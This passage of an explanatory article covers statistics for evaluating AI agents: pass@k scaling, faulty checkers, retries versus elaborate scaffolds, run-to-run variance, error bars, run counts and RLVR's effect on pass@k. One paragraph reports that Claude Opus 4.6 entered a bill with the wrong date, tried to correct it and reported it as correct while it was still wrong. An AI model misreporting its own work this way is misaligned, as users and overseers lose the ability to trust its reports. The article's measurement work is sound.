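−log(pass@k)  ≈  a × k^(−b)
```

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model and benchmark. When pass@k is close to 1, the left side approximately equals the share of unsolved tasks, so that share shrinks by a fixed factor each time k doubles.

This looked odd because the chance of no success on any single task falls exponentially with the number of attempts, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the exponential fall on 128 mathematics problems and traced the power law to how difficulty varies across tasks. They proved that, under mild conditions, the benchmark's curve follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). For the evenly spread agent, b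 = 1.

They also explained an exception from an experiment on jailbreaking, where each attempt is meant to trick a model into answering a harmful request. The success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law because every test prompt eventually worked on that model, leaving no group of nearly impossible tasks to slow the curve.

*Beyond Pass@k* describes pass@k as a weighted average over thresholds of success probability. For each threshold t, it takes the share of tasks on which the agent's success probability is at least t and gives that share the weight k(1 − t)^(k−1). At k = 1, all thresholds have equal weight. At k = 10, half of the weight is on thresholds below 6.7%, and at k = 100, half is on thresholds below 0.7%. So pass@100 is roughly the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in a hundred or so tries, and it hardly distinguishes a task solved 10% of the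 time from one solved 90% of the time. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that the agent has any chance of solving.

### When k decides which agent is better

Two agents can swap places as k grows. Suppose Agent C solves six of ten tasks 90% of the time and never solves the other four, while Agent D solves every task 30% of the time:

| | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
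|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 54.0% | 59.4% | 59.9% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Agent D | 30.0% | 51.0% | 65.7% | 83.2% | 97.2% |

Agent C leads by 24 points when each agent gets one attempt, but Agent D leads when each gets three or more. Both rankings are correct, because pass@1 and pass@10 suit different users.

If one agent were at least as good as the other at every threshold, it would lead for every k. But C has more tasks than D above any threshold between 30% and 90%, and D has more above any lower threshold. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, proves that two pass@k curves cross no more often than the lead changes as the threshold moves from 0 to 1. The lead changes once between C and D, so their curves cross at most once.

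When two pass@k curves cross on a plot, the crossing may be noise. The estimates for k = 50 and k = 51 come from the same attempts and are almost perfectly correlated, so separate error bars at each k cannot establish that the models have switched order. Yang requires a single confidence band for the whole difference between the curves, which must lie above zero at some smaller k and below zero at some larger one. He applied this test to nine public models, comparing each with the model it was trained from, on single answers to mathematics problems. The plotted curves crossed in six of the nine pairs. Only one crossing passed the test, narrowly, and it failed after correction for multiple comparisons.

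The limit on answer length also affected whether the curves crossed. Yang compared the model DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model on the same 1,000 problems. The curves did not cross with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer. They crossed visibly at 16,000 and 32,000, but only the crossing at 32,000 passed the statistical test. The base model writes longer answers, and the 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of them, compared with 12.2% of DeepScaleR's. Truncated answers count as wrong, so the base model was marked wrong on some problems it could solve. Step and time limits could distort the comparison of two agents in the same way.

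A lead can also shrink without reversing. Milletarì and Kundu compared two versions of Qwen-3.8-27B, one with extra training, on the Thinkingbox business tasks. The version with extra training led by about 9 points at pass@1. The difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost vanished at pass@20.

### How a faulty checker inflates pass@k

So far every recorded success has been a real one. Tests sometimes accept wrong code, however, and each further attempt is another chance for that to happen. Suppose an agent solves half of a benchmark's tasks with probability 0.5 per attempt and can never solve the rest, and the checker accepts 2% of wrong attempts:

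| k | True pass@k | Reported pass@k | Inflation in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 26.5% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 48.4% | 53.4% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 50.0% | 59.1% | 9.2 |
| 100 | 50.0% | 93.4% | 43.4 |

The fault produces a false pass on only 2% of the unsolvable tasks with one attempt, but on about 87% with 100 attempts (1 − 0.98^100 = 0.867). The example assumes that false passes are equally likely on every unsolvable task. In a real benchmark they cluster where the tests are weak, so the inflation would level off once most of the weakly tested tasks had produced one.

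Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*), studied systems that retry until their tests pass and then submit the result. Retrying gives such a system more chances to find a solution that passes, but it does not make a passing solution more likely to be correct. Even with unlimited attempts, the system's accuracy cannot exceed the share of its passing solutions that are correct. If a stronger model's accuracy on a single attempt is above that limit, a weaker model cannot match that accuracy by retrying.

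The ceiling on accuracy from retries was measured on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. Each model retried until a solution passed the original tests, and much larger test suites were then used to check whether that solution was correct. For example, one HumanEval problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. One model's solution also rounded each number down to an integer, but it passed the original tests because they contained only integers. Weaker models produced such false passes more often, and several could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt score with any number of retries. Most of the effect came from weak tests on part of the benchmark. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted solutions were correct.

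False passes also make up a larger share of accepted solutions as retries continue. Stroebl and colleagues explain this with a simple model whose values they took from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In that model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a success probability of 0.87, and 42% are hard, with a success probability of 0.13. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. Most easy tasks pass on the first attempt, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks. These values imply that 84% of the solutions accepted on the first attempt are correct, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct solution does good, the second attempt is still worth making, but the third is a net loss even when computing is free.

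They then repeated the calculation with real samples, up to 200 per task. When the penalty for a false pass was four times the reward for a correct solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. The false-pass rate rose much more gradually for Code Llama, and many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. These were older models writing short functions, so the numbers do not transfer to current agents, but the ceiling applies to any system that relies on a checker with false passes.

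Inconsistent tests can also raise the score, because an agent with 250 attempts has many chances to pass by luck. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks had test suites that could give different verdicts on the same code. In two tasks, a solution that leaves the items of a Python set unordered passes only when they happen to come out in the expected order. Results were similar without the affected tasks, so these tests do not explain the rise from 15.9% to 56%.

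### Simple retries against elaborate agents

If retries alone raise a score, a scaffold that retries internally will look better than one that does not, even if its other features don't help. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, tested this on HumanEval with three published agents. LDB debugs its code by running it, Reflexion has the model write down why an attempt failed, and LATS searches through alternative solutions. All three check their code against the example tests in the problem description and try again when it fails.

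Kapoor and colleagues compared these agents with three much simpler methods that use the same example tests:

- *Retry* calls the model up to five times at temperature 0 until the tests pass.
- *Warming* does the same but raises the temperature step by step from 0 to 0.5.
- *Escalation* starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

Each method ran five times on all 164 problems. The best of the elaborate agents was not significantly more accurate than warming. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Escalation was more accurate than LDB with GPT-3.5 and cost less than half as much.

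The papers that introduced the three agents attributed their scores to planning, reflection or debugging, but none compared its agent with plain retries. Kapoor and colleagues therefore argue that evaluations should control for cost even when cost doesn't matter to the people using them, because otherwise a developer can rise on a leaderboard just by paying for more attempts. They acknowledge that elaborate methods might help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench, and that OpenAI's o1, which was trained to be better at extended reasoning, scored higher than GPT-4o did with retries at equal computing cost.

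Giving two agents the same number of attempts does not make the comparison equal, because attempts differ in price. Brown and colleagues ran three models in the same scaffold on SWE-bench Lite:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51.00 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39.00 |

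The prices are from 2024, but the method still applies. A scaffold that costs five times as much per task as a simple one should have to beat the score the simple one gets with five attempts. The ranking can depend on the task as well as the budget. With equal computation, Llama 3 8B solved more of the mathematics problems than Llama 3 70B, but the larger model was almost always ahead on competitive programming.

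DeepSeek's 29.6% in the table is flattering because it is a pass@5 score, which depends on tests that a developer with an open bug does not have. A fair comparison would also include a selection rule that the developer could run, as the retry experiments on HumanEval did by using only the example tests.

### When counting any success is fair

In defence of pass@k, Brown and colleagues point out that when a proof checker can test every attempt, a higher score means more theorems proved. Stroebl and colleagues agree in this case, because a proof checker never passes a wrong proof, so the ceiling they describe does not apply.

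Without such a check, most of the benefit disappears. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. To select an answer from these attempts, Brown and colleagues tried majority voting and two methods based on a reward model, a second model that scores answers. From 100 to 10,000 attempts, the largest improvement with any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A better method might identify more of the correct answers, because the reasoning behind them was usually sound. On a simpler set of problems, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct answers, and more than 90% followed valid steps.

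Software falls between these cases. A pass@k score on a coding benchmark applies to a user only to the extent that the user's tests are as strict as the benchmark's.

Failed attempts also have to use few resources and do no harm. Milletarì and Kundu note that retries can be undesirable on long tasks, where each one takes substantial time and computation. Shi and colleagues reset all the business software before every attempt, which a company cannot do with its live accounts. In one of their expense tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 entered a bill with the wrong date, noticed the error, tried to correct it and reported the bill as correctly dated, but the date in the accounts was still wrong. A user who relied on that report would have seen no reason to try again.

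## How much does an average move between runs, and how many runs are enough?

Averaging several runs avoids the inflation that comes from publishing the best one, but the average is still an estimate. It would change if the developer repeated the runs or if the benchmark had used other tasks. An improvement means little unless it is large compared with both kinds of variation.

### Ten runs of twelve agents

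Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores move between runs on SWE-bench Verified. They ran three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) in two scaffolds, with each combination at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0, which makes twelve agents. Each agent attempted all 500 tasks ten times, giving 60,000 attempts and 1.88 million tool calls. One scaffold was R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it, and the other was nano-agent, which had not been used to train any of the models.

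In the table, "SD" is the standard deviation of the ten scores and "spread" is the highest score minus the lowest, both in points.

| Model and scaffold | Mean, recommended temperature | SD | Spread | Mean, temperature 0 | SD | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% | 0.7 | 2.2 | 16.4% | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 | 5.0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 | 3.6 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 3.2 |
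| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 | 5.4 | 19.2% | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 | 3.2 | 63.8% | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 1.5 | 4.8 | 35.4% | 1.7 | 5.8 |

A paper that reported one run of Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0 could have reported a score anywhere from 60.6% to 66.6%. The standard deviation summarizes this variation better than the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because the gap grows with the number of runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap averages 1.7 standard deviations for three runs and 3.1 for ten.

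Even the standard deviations are rough, since ten runs estimate one only to within about a quarter of its value, so the 0.7 and 1.2 for Qwen3-32B in nano-agent could easily be estimates of the same number. Bjarnason and colleagues also cite Shen and colleagues (2026), who found a median of 1.2 points in their experiments on this benchmark.

### Why the standard deviation is about 1.5 points

A single attempt at task *i* has a variance of p_i(1 − p_i), which is 0.25 when the task is a coin toss and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. If the attempts at different tasks are independent, their variances add up. The score is the number of successes divided by the number of tasks N, so:

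```
run-to-run standard deviation  =  √( sum over tasks of p_i(1 − p_i) ) / N
```

With 500 tasks and a mean p(1 − p) of 0.1, p(1 − p) sums to 50 across tasks. The square root of that sum is 7.1 tasks, or 1.4 percentage points, close to the measured median of 1.5.

The mean of p(1 − p) also equals an agent's gain from a second attempt, so an agent whose pass@2 is 10 points above its pass@1 has a mean p(1 − p) of 0.1. Agents that gain more from a second attempt therefore have scores that vary more between runs.

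The standard deviation of a score on 500 tasks cannot exceed 2.2 points, which it reaches when every task has a 50% chance of success. Longer tasks make a score noisier only if they bring more success probabilities close to 50%. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the variance, because they found that two attempts at the same task typically diverge within the first 1% of their length, as the two attempts at the Paginator task did after 93 tokens. But early divergence does not by itself make a score noisy, since two attempts can differ from the fifth token onwards and both succeed.

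The formula fails if something affects a whole run at once. For example, a slow server could cause timeouts on many tasks in the same run, so the score would vary more between runs than the formula predicts.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the same reasoning to get a better estimate from the same data. An evaluator can compute the variance of each task's results across the runs, average it over the tasks and divide by N, instead of taking the standard deviation of a few run scores. In a simulation with 100 tasks, five runs and a success probability of 0.5 throughout, the usual variance estimate was about 500 times more variable than this one. The advantage is greatest at a probability of 0.5 and shrinks when most tasks are nearly certain to pass or fail. Comparing the two estimates is also a check on independence. If the run scores vary clearly more than the task-level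 results imply, something probably affected whole runs.

### Temperature 0 changes the agent more than the noise

None of the six combinations had a lower standard deviation at temperature 0, and four had a higher one. The estimates don't suggest that greedy decoding reduces noise, but they are too rough to show that it adds any.

DeepSWE-preview lost 11.0 points in nano-agent and 15.2 in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2 moved by 0.3 and 0.5. We can judge these differences by their *standard error*, the standard deviation of an estimate. For the mean of ten runs, it is the run-to-run standard deviation divided by √10. DeepSWE-preview's 11-point loss has a standard error below 0.5 points, so chance cannot explain it. Devstral-2's 0.3-point change has a standard error of 0.6 points, so it could easily be chance.

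Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise and illustrates why with true-or-false questions. Suppose a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 0 it always gives the more probable answer, so it is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest. The randomness within each question disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 in both cases, but reruns can reduce part of it at the original temperature and none of it at temperature 0.

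### The choice of tasks

Miller treats a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a large imaginary pool of similar tasks. A different draw might have been easier or harder, and this adds a second source of error. With K runs, the variance of the average score is:

```
variance  =  ( variance of p_i between tasks  +  mean of p_i(1 − p_i) / K ) / N
```

K divides only the part that comes from repeated attempts. With pass/fail grading and one run, the two parts in the brackets add up to s(1 − s), where s is the expected score. For a score of 35% this is 0.2275, which over 500 tasks gives a standard error of 2.1 points. If the mean p(1 − p) is 0.1, attempts alone account for 1.4 points and the choice of tasks for 1.6. (The squares add up, not the figures themselves.)

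| Runs averaged | Standard error for these 500 tasks | Standard error for tasks like these |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 36 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| no limit | 0 | 1.6 |

Which column applies depends on the claim. Only the given tasks matter in Wang's examples of a driving test with published questions and a list of important open problems. Most people, though, want to know how well an agent fixes bugs in general, not how it did on 500 particular GitHub issues, so they need the right-hand column. Even that column is optimistic, because the benchmark's 12 projects are not a random sample of the world's software, and no standard error accounts for the difference.

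### Two ways to get an error bar wrong

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For one run at 35% on 500 tasks, the interval extends about 4.2 percentage points each way.

Pooling several runs and treating every attempt as independent gives the wrong standard error. For ten runs of 500 tasks, or 5,000 attempts, it gives 0.7 points, while the correct values in the table above are 0.4 for the fixed tasks and 1.7 for similar ones. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this error with 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, using two prompts and five runs of each. The pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on their leaderboard were too close to separate.

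Miller recommends averaging the attempts at each task and then computing the standard error across these task averages. Mustahsan and colleagues print the pooled formula, but their published intervals are much wider than this formula gives. They asked GPT-5 with web search 50 questions, 64 times each, and it was right 77.3% of the time. The pooled formula gives a margin of error of 1.5 points for this result, but the published margin is 8.5 points, which matches the variation between the 50 questions.

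The other mistake is to ignore groups of related tasks. Several questions about one passage of text tend to be easy or hard together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller corrects for this with *clustered* standard errors. For every pair of questions in the same group, the formula multiplies their two deviations from the average score, and it adds these products to the variance:

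```
clustered SE²  =  ordinary SE²  +  (1/N²) × sum over pairs in the same group of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)
```

Here s_i is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. On the reading benchmark DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

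The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are also grouped, by the 12 projects they come from. If an agent does better on some projects than on others, 2.1 points is an underestimate. But the clustered formula works poorly with so few groups, so it would not reliably measure the size of the underestimate.

### Comparing two agents task by task

When two agents attempt the same tasks, a hard task lowers both scores, so a good part of the error from the choice of tasks cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Combining their standard errors as if they had taken separate tests ignores this. For two agents that each score around 35% on the same 500 tasks, with one run each, that method gives the difference a standard error of √(2.1² + 2.1²), or 3.0 points, so only a gap of about 6 points or more would be significant at the 5% level.

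A *paired* comparison uses this by subtracting the two results on each task and computing the standard error of the differences. The saving depends on how strongly the agents' success probabilities are correlated across tasks. In this example, a correlation of 0.8 gives the following standard errors for the gap:

| | One run each | Ten runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Paired | 2.2 | 1.2 |

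Pairing and averaging work best together, because pairing removes most of the error from the tasks and averaging removes most of the error from the attempts. Wang reports the same pattern for HumanEval, where two typical models that solve about half of the problems must differ by 11 points to be told apart without either method, by 8 with either one alone, and by 2 to 4 with both.

Wang also compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found a rule of thumb. With one attempt per task, the paired standard error of the gap between two models is roughly the ordinary standard error of one model's score, √(s(1 − s)/N). Readers can apply this without task-level results. For two scores near 35% on SWE-bench Verified, it gives 2.1 points, so a gap between single runs should exceed about 4 points to be taken seriously.

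In the statistical model behind this rule, half of a single run's variance comes from attempts and half from tasks. For the twelve agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, this implies run-to-run standard deviations between 1.2 and 1.5 points. The measured values range from 0.7 to 1.8, but much of that spread may come from estimating each value from only ten runs.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for comparing two agents that were each run once with pass/fail results. The test ignores tasks that both agents solved or both failed. If the first agent solves 70 tasks that the second fails, and the second solves 55 that the first fails, the first leads by 15 tasks, or 3 points. The test statistic is (15 − 1)²/(70 + 55) = 1.57, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

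*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) objects to drawing conclusions from single runs. In its example, a test correctly described the two runs but could not establish that the two methods differed, because there were too few runs to estimate how much each method varies. This is stricter than Miller's analysis, in which one run per agent is enough for a valid (if weak) test because the task-level differences already include the randomness of the attempts. The two positions differ on whether something, such as server problems, can shift the results of a whole run. If it can, one run per agent gives no way to detect it.

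### How many runs it takes to detect an improvement

A valid test can still miss most real improvements. A test's *power* is the probability that it detects an improvement of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%.

Suppose each agent gets n runs and the run-to-run standard deviation is σ. The gap between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To be significant at the 5% level, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 of these standard errors. If the true improvement is δ, the observed gap lands above δ minus 0.84 standard errors 80% of the time. So δ has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives:

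```
n  =  2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²
```

With σ = 1.5 and δ = 2, n is 8.8, which rounds up to nine runs per agent. Halving the improvement quadruples the number of runs, so a 1-point improvement takes 36. Bjarnason and colleagues tabulated the result for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they had measured:

| True improvement | Runs per agent, σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
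| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Stricter standards require more runs. Detecting a 2-point difference with σ = 1.5 takes 14 runs at the 1% significance level, or 15 at the 5% level with 95% power.

The formula also gives the smallest improvement that a test would reliably detect with a given number of runs. With the usual single run per agent and σ = 1.5, that is 5.9 points. If a developer makes a change that has no effect and compares one run before with one run after, the new score will be at least 2 points higher 17% of the time and at least 3 points higher 8% of the time. This applies equally to changes of prompt, model or scaffold. Rerunning the unchanged agent shows how large these chance gaps are.

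### What nine runs do not establish

Bjarnason and colleagues assume that σ is known in advance and equal for both agents, and that scores follow a bell curve. The bell curve looks reasonable, since 11 of their 12 sets of ten scores passed a normality test, although such a test has little power with ten values. Assuming that σ is known matters for the small entries in the table. An evaluator who makes two runs per agent and estimates σ from those runs needs a gap of 4.3 standard errors, rather than the 1.96 that is enough when σ is known. Planning with the σ = 0.7 column is also risky, because it rests on the lowest of twelve rough estimates.

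A more important assumption is that the tasks are fixed. Nine runs per agent can show that one agent is 2 points better on these 500 tasks, and for that purpose pairing by task brings nothing extra, because both agents face the same tasks in every run. To show that the agent is better on tasks of this kind, the evaluator has to pair the results and use Miller's formula for the smallest detectable improvement:

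```
δ  =  2.80 × √( (ω² + v_A/K + v_B/K) / N )
```

Here v_A and v_B are each agent's mean p(1 − p), K is the number of runs per agent, and ω² measures how much the true gap between the agents varies from task to task. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, ω² is 0.051. With nine runs per agent, the smallest detectable improvement is 3.4 points, and adding more runs cannot bring it below 2.8.

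The limit is much lower for closely related agents, because they tend to do well and badly on the same tasks. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, again on SWE-bench Verified, and found that the error from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the error from single attempts. With the attempt noise in the example above, the limit would fall from 2.8 points to about 0.9. In Wang's comparison, one run led the other by 1.7 standard errors with one attempt per task, and by 3.5 when each task's results were averaged over five consecutive checkpoints.

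### Bayesian intervals

Hariri and colleagues (ICLR 2026) propose replacing both pass@k and the plain average with their Bayesian estimate, which initially assumes that every success probability is equally likely. The same calculation gives a *credible interval*, the range that contains the agent's true average success probability with, say, 95% probability. They advise against declaring a winner when two intervals overlap.

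The method gives an exact standard deviation even with very few attempts, whereas the usual formula gives an error of zero if an agent fails every time. It also handles partial credit, and it can start from an older version's results so that a new version needs fewer runs. In simulations, a few old results per question improved the ranking of new models, but eight or more could make the ranking worse once enough new results had come in.

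The intervals also show that small differences between models can take many runs to detect. Hariri and colleagues simulated models as sets of 30 biased coins, one per question. Two of these, with true averages of 60.8% and 62.1%, came out in the right order 84% of the time after 80 runs, and it took about 199 runs to reach 95%. When 20 real models were ranked using 80 runs on AIME'25, a set of 30 competition problems, and models too close to separate shared a rank, there were only 11 distinct ranks.

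The starting assumption causes trouble when there are many tasks and few runs. If an agent solves 35% of 500 tasks in one run, the estimate (c + 1)/(n + 2) averages 45%, with a 95% interval of roughly 43% to 47%. If the agent still averages 35% after ten runs, the estimate is 37.5%. This happens because assuming that each task's success probability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 implies, across 500 independent tasks, near certainty that the average is close to 50%. The estimate can be converted back to the plain average, with a rescaled standard deviation, but printing the unconverted estimate beside other people's averages will mislead readers.

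These intervals apply only to the fixed set of tasks. Hariri and colleagues say that their method does not correct for a biased benchmark or for a shift to different tasks. The overlap rule is also stricter than a direct test of the difference. Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores is 1.4 times as large as the direct test requires.

### Intraclass correlation

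Mustahsan and colleagues take a measure from psychology and medicine, the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), and propose reporting it next to accuracy. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

```
ICC  =  variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)
```

The variance within tasks is the mean of p(1 − p). The ICC is 1 if an agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, and 0 if it has the same success probability on every task.

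Mustahsan and colleagues measured the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of agents on GAIA, a set of 165 questions at three levels of difficulty that require tools and several steps of reasoning, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. Most agents answered each question 64 times. On the hardest level of GAIA, GPT-4o with web search had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.30, while GPT-5 with web search had an accuracy of 44.2% and an ICC of 0.63. The researchers interpret this difference as a dramatic gain in consistency.

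GPT-5's results on a given question varied more from one attempt to the next than GPT-4o's, with a variance within tasks of about 0.09 compared with about 0.04. Its ICC was still higher because it solved some questions often and others rarely, while GPT-4o failed on almost all of them. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task would have an ICC of 0, although most people would call it consistent. The variance within tasks, which Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting, is easier to interpret.

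They also argue that an accuracy gain is trustworthy only if the ICC improves too. On FRAMES, GPT-5 with search scored 77.3% and GPT-4o with search scored 63.5%, but GPT-5's ICC was lower (0.50 against 0.74). With 64 attempts per question, variation between attempts gives this 14-point gap a standard error of only 0.7 points, so the gain on those 50 questions is clearly real regardless of the ICC.

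They recommend 8 to 16 attempts per task for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, based on when the ICC settles as attempts accumulate. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA level, the ICC fell from 0.43 with two attempts to 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. Most of this drift comes from their formula. They estimate the variance between tasks from each task's average result, but with T attempts, the variance of those averages also includes 1/T of the variance within tasks. If the true ICC is just under 0.30, this error alone produces estimates of 0.48, 0.35 and 0.30 at those numbers of attempts. Subtracting the extra variance removes the drift, so the advice is of little use for deciding how many attempts an accuracy score needs.

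### Small benchmarks

Many agent benchmarks are small because each task is expensive to build, and most of the error in their scores then comes from the choice of tasks. Suppose an agent scores 80% on 89 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five attempts per task. If half of the single-attempt variance comes from differences between attempts, as Wang's rule implies, the 95% margin of error is 2.6 points for the agent's average on those 89 tasks. It rises to 6.4 points if the score is used to estimate the agent's average on similar tasks, because the choice of tasks then adds error. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for basing its confidence intervals only on the variation between attempts.

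A low success rate on a small benchmark gives little evidence about which model is better. On SaaS-Bench, a set of 106 office tasks from Shi and colleagues, the best models fully completed four tasks (3.8%) and several others completed two (1.9%). Even four against none would not be significant, because four disagreements between equally good models would all favour the same model one time in eight. The partial-credit scores contain more information per task, but the top three models are within 0.7 points of each other.

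The bell-curve approximation is also unreliable here. Bowyer and colleagues (2025) found that confidence intervals based on it are badly calibrated with fewer than a few hundred tasks, and can collapse to zero width or extend beyond 100%. They recommend Bayesian intervals or methods designed for small samples.

One defence of small benchmarks is that their tasks are so hard that even a single success is impressive, since nobody can guess the answer to an important open problem. Wang accepts this for a first success, but points out that once some agents succeed some of the time, the ordinary statistics apply again. If benchmarks keep getting smaller and harder, each attempt has to provide more information than a pass or fail. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gets more from each attempt by measuring the finished product on a continuous scale, over 52 runs of each model and scaffold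 pairing on a single coding task. This shows in detail how results vary on that task, but not how the agents would compare on others.

### More tasks or more runs?

An evaluator who can run 400 attempts could try 100 tasks four times each or 10 tasks forty times each. The noise from random variation between attempts is the same either way, because it depends only on the total number of attempts. The error from the choice of tasks shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that it is best to use as many different tasks as possible and repeat them only when there are no more. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, the standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks than with 10.

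This assumes that new tasks are free. Zhou and Wen add the cost of building and checking a task and derive the best number of runs:

```
best number of runs  =  √( (variance within × cost of a new task) / (variance between × cost of one attempt) )
```

In the 35% example, the variance is 0.1 within tasks and 0.1275 between them. If a new task costs as much as 50 attempts, the best number of attempts per task is about six. Nearby numbers give almost the same precision, so an evaluator doesn't need to calculate the best one exactly.

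Zhou and Wen doubt that repeating runs adds much precision. On their programming problems, unlimited runs would have narrowed a model's confidence interval by 14% in the median case and 23% at most. They still recommend two or three runs, because an evaluator needs them to separate the variance between runs from the variance between tasks. Wang, by contrast, finds that averaging several attempts can make a comparison several times more sensitive. The results are compatible because Zhou and Wen's figures are for one model's score, which averaging leaves fully exposed to differences between tasks, while Wang's are for the gap between two similar models, where most of those differences cancel. A few runs are therefore enough to estimate one agent's score, and extra runs are most useful to a developer testing whether a small change improved an agent.

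## Does training add new abilities or make success more frequent?

Suppose training raises a model's pass@1 from 30% to 60%. The *base model*, the model before this training, may have solved each task in 30% of attempts, while the trained model solves each in 60%. pass@10 then rises from 97.2% to almost 100%, so a user with a good checker could have got nearly the same results by retrying with the base model. Or the base model may always have solved three tasks in ten and never the others, while the trained model always solves those three and three more. pass@10 then rises from 30% to 60%, and retrying with the base model would not have helped.

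Researchers tell these cases apart by comparing a model's pass@k curves before and after training. Most of this work concerns *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which an attempt earns a reward if it passes an automatic check, such as a set of unit tests or a comparison with a known answer.

### Better at one attempt, worse at 256

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics tests used Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six problem sets ranging from school arithmetic to AIME 2024, a US competition. Both versions of each model received the same prompt, without worked examples, and usually made between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem at temperature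 0.6.

The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| | Training problems, pass@1 | pass@256 | Unseen problems, pass@1 | pass@256 |
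|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 450 steps, the model has the highest pass@1 in the table but the lowest pass@256. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by 2 points. On the unseen problems, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points over the same period and pass@256 fell by 4.4 points.

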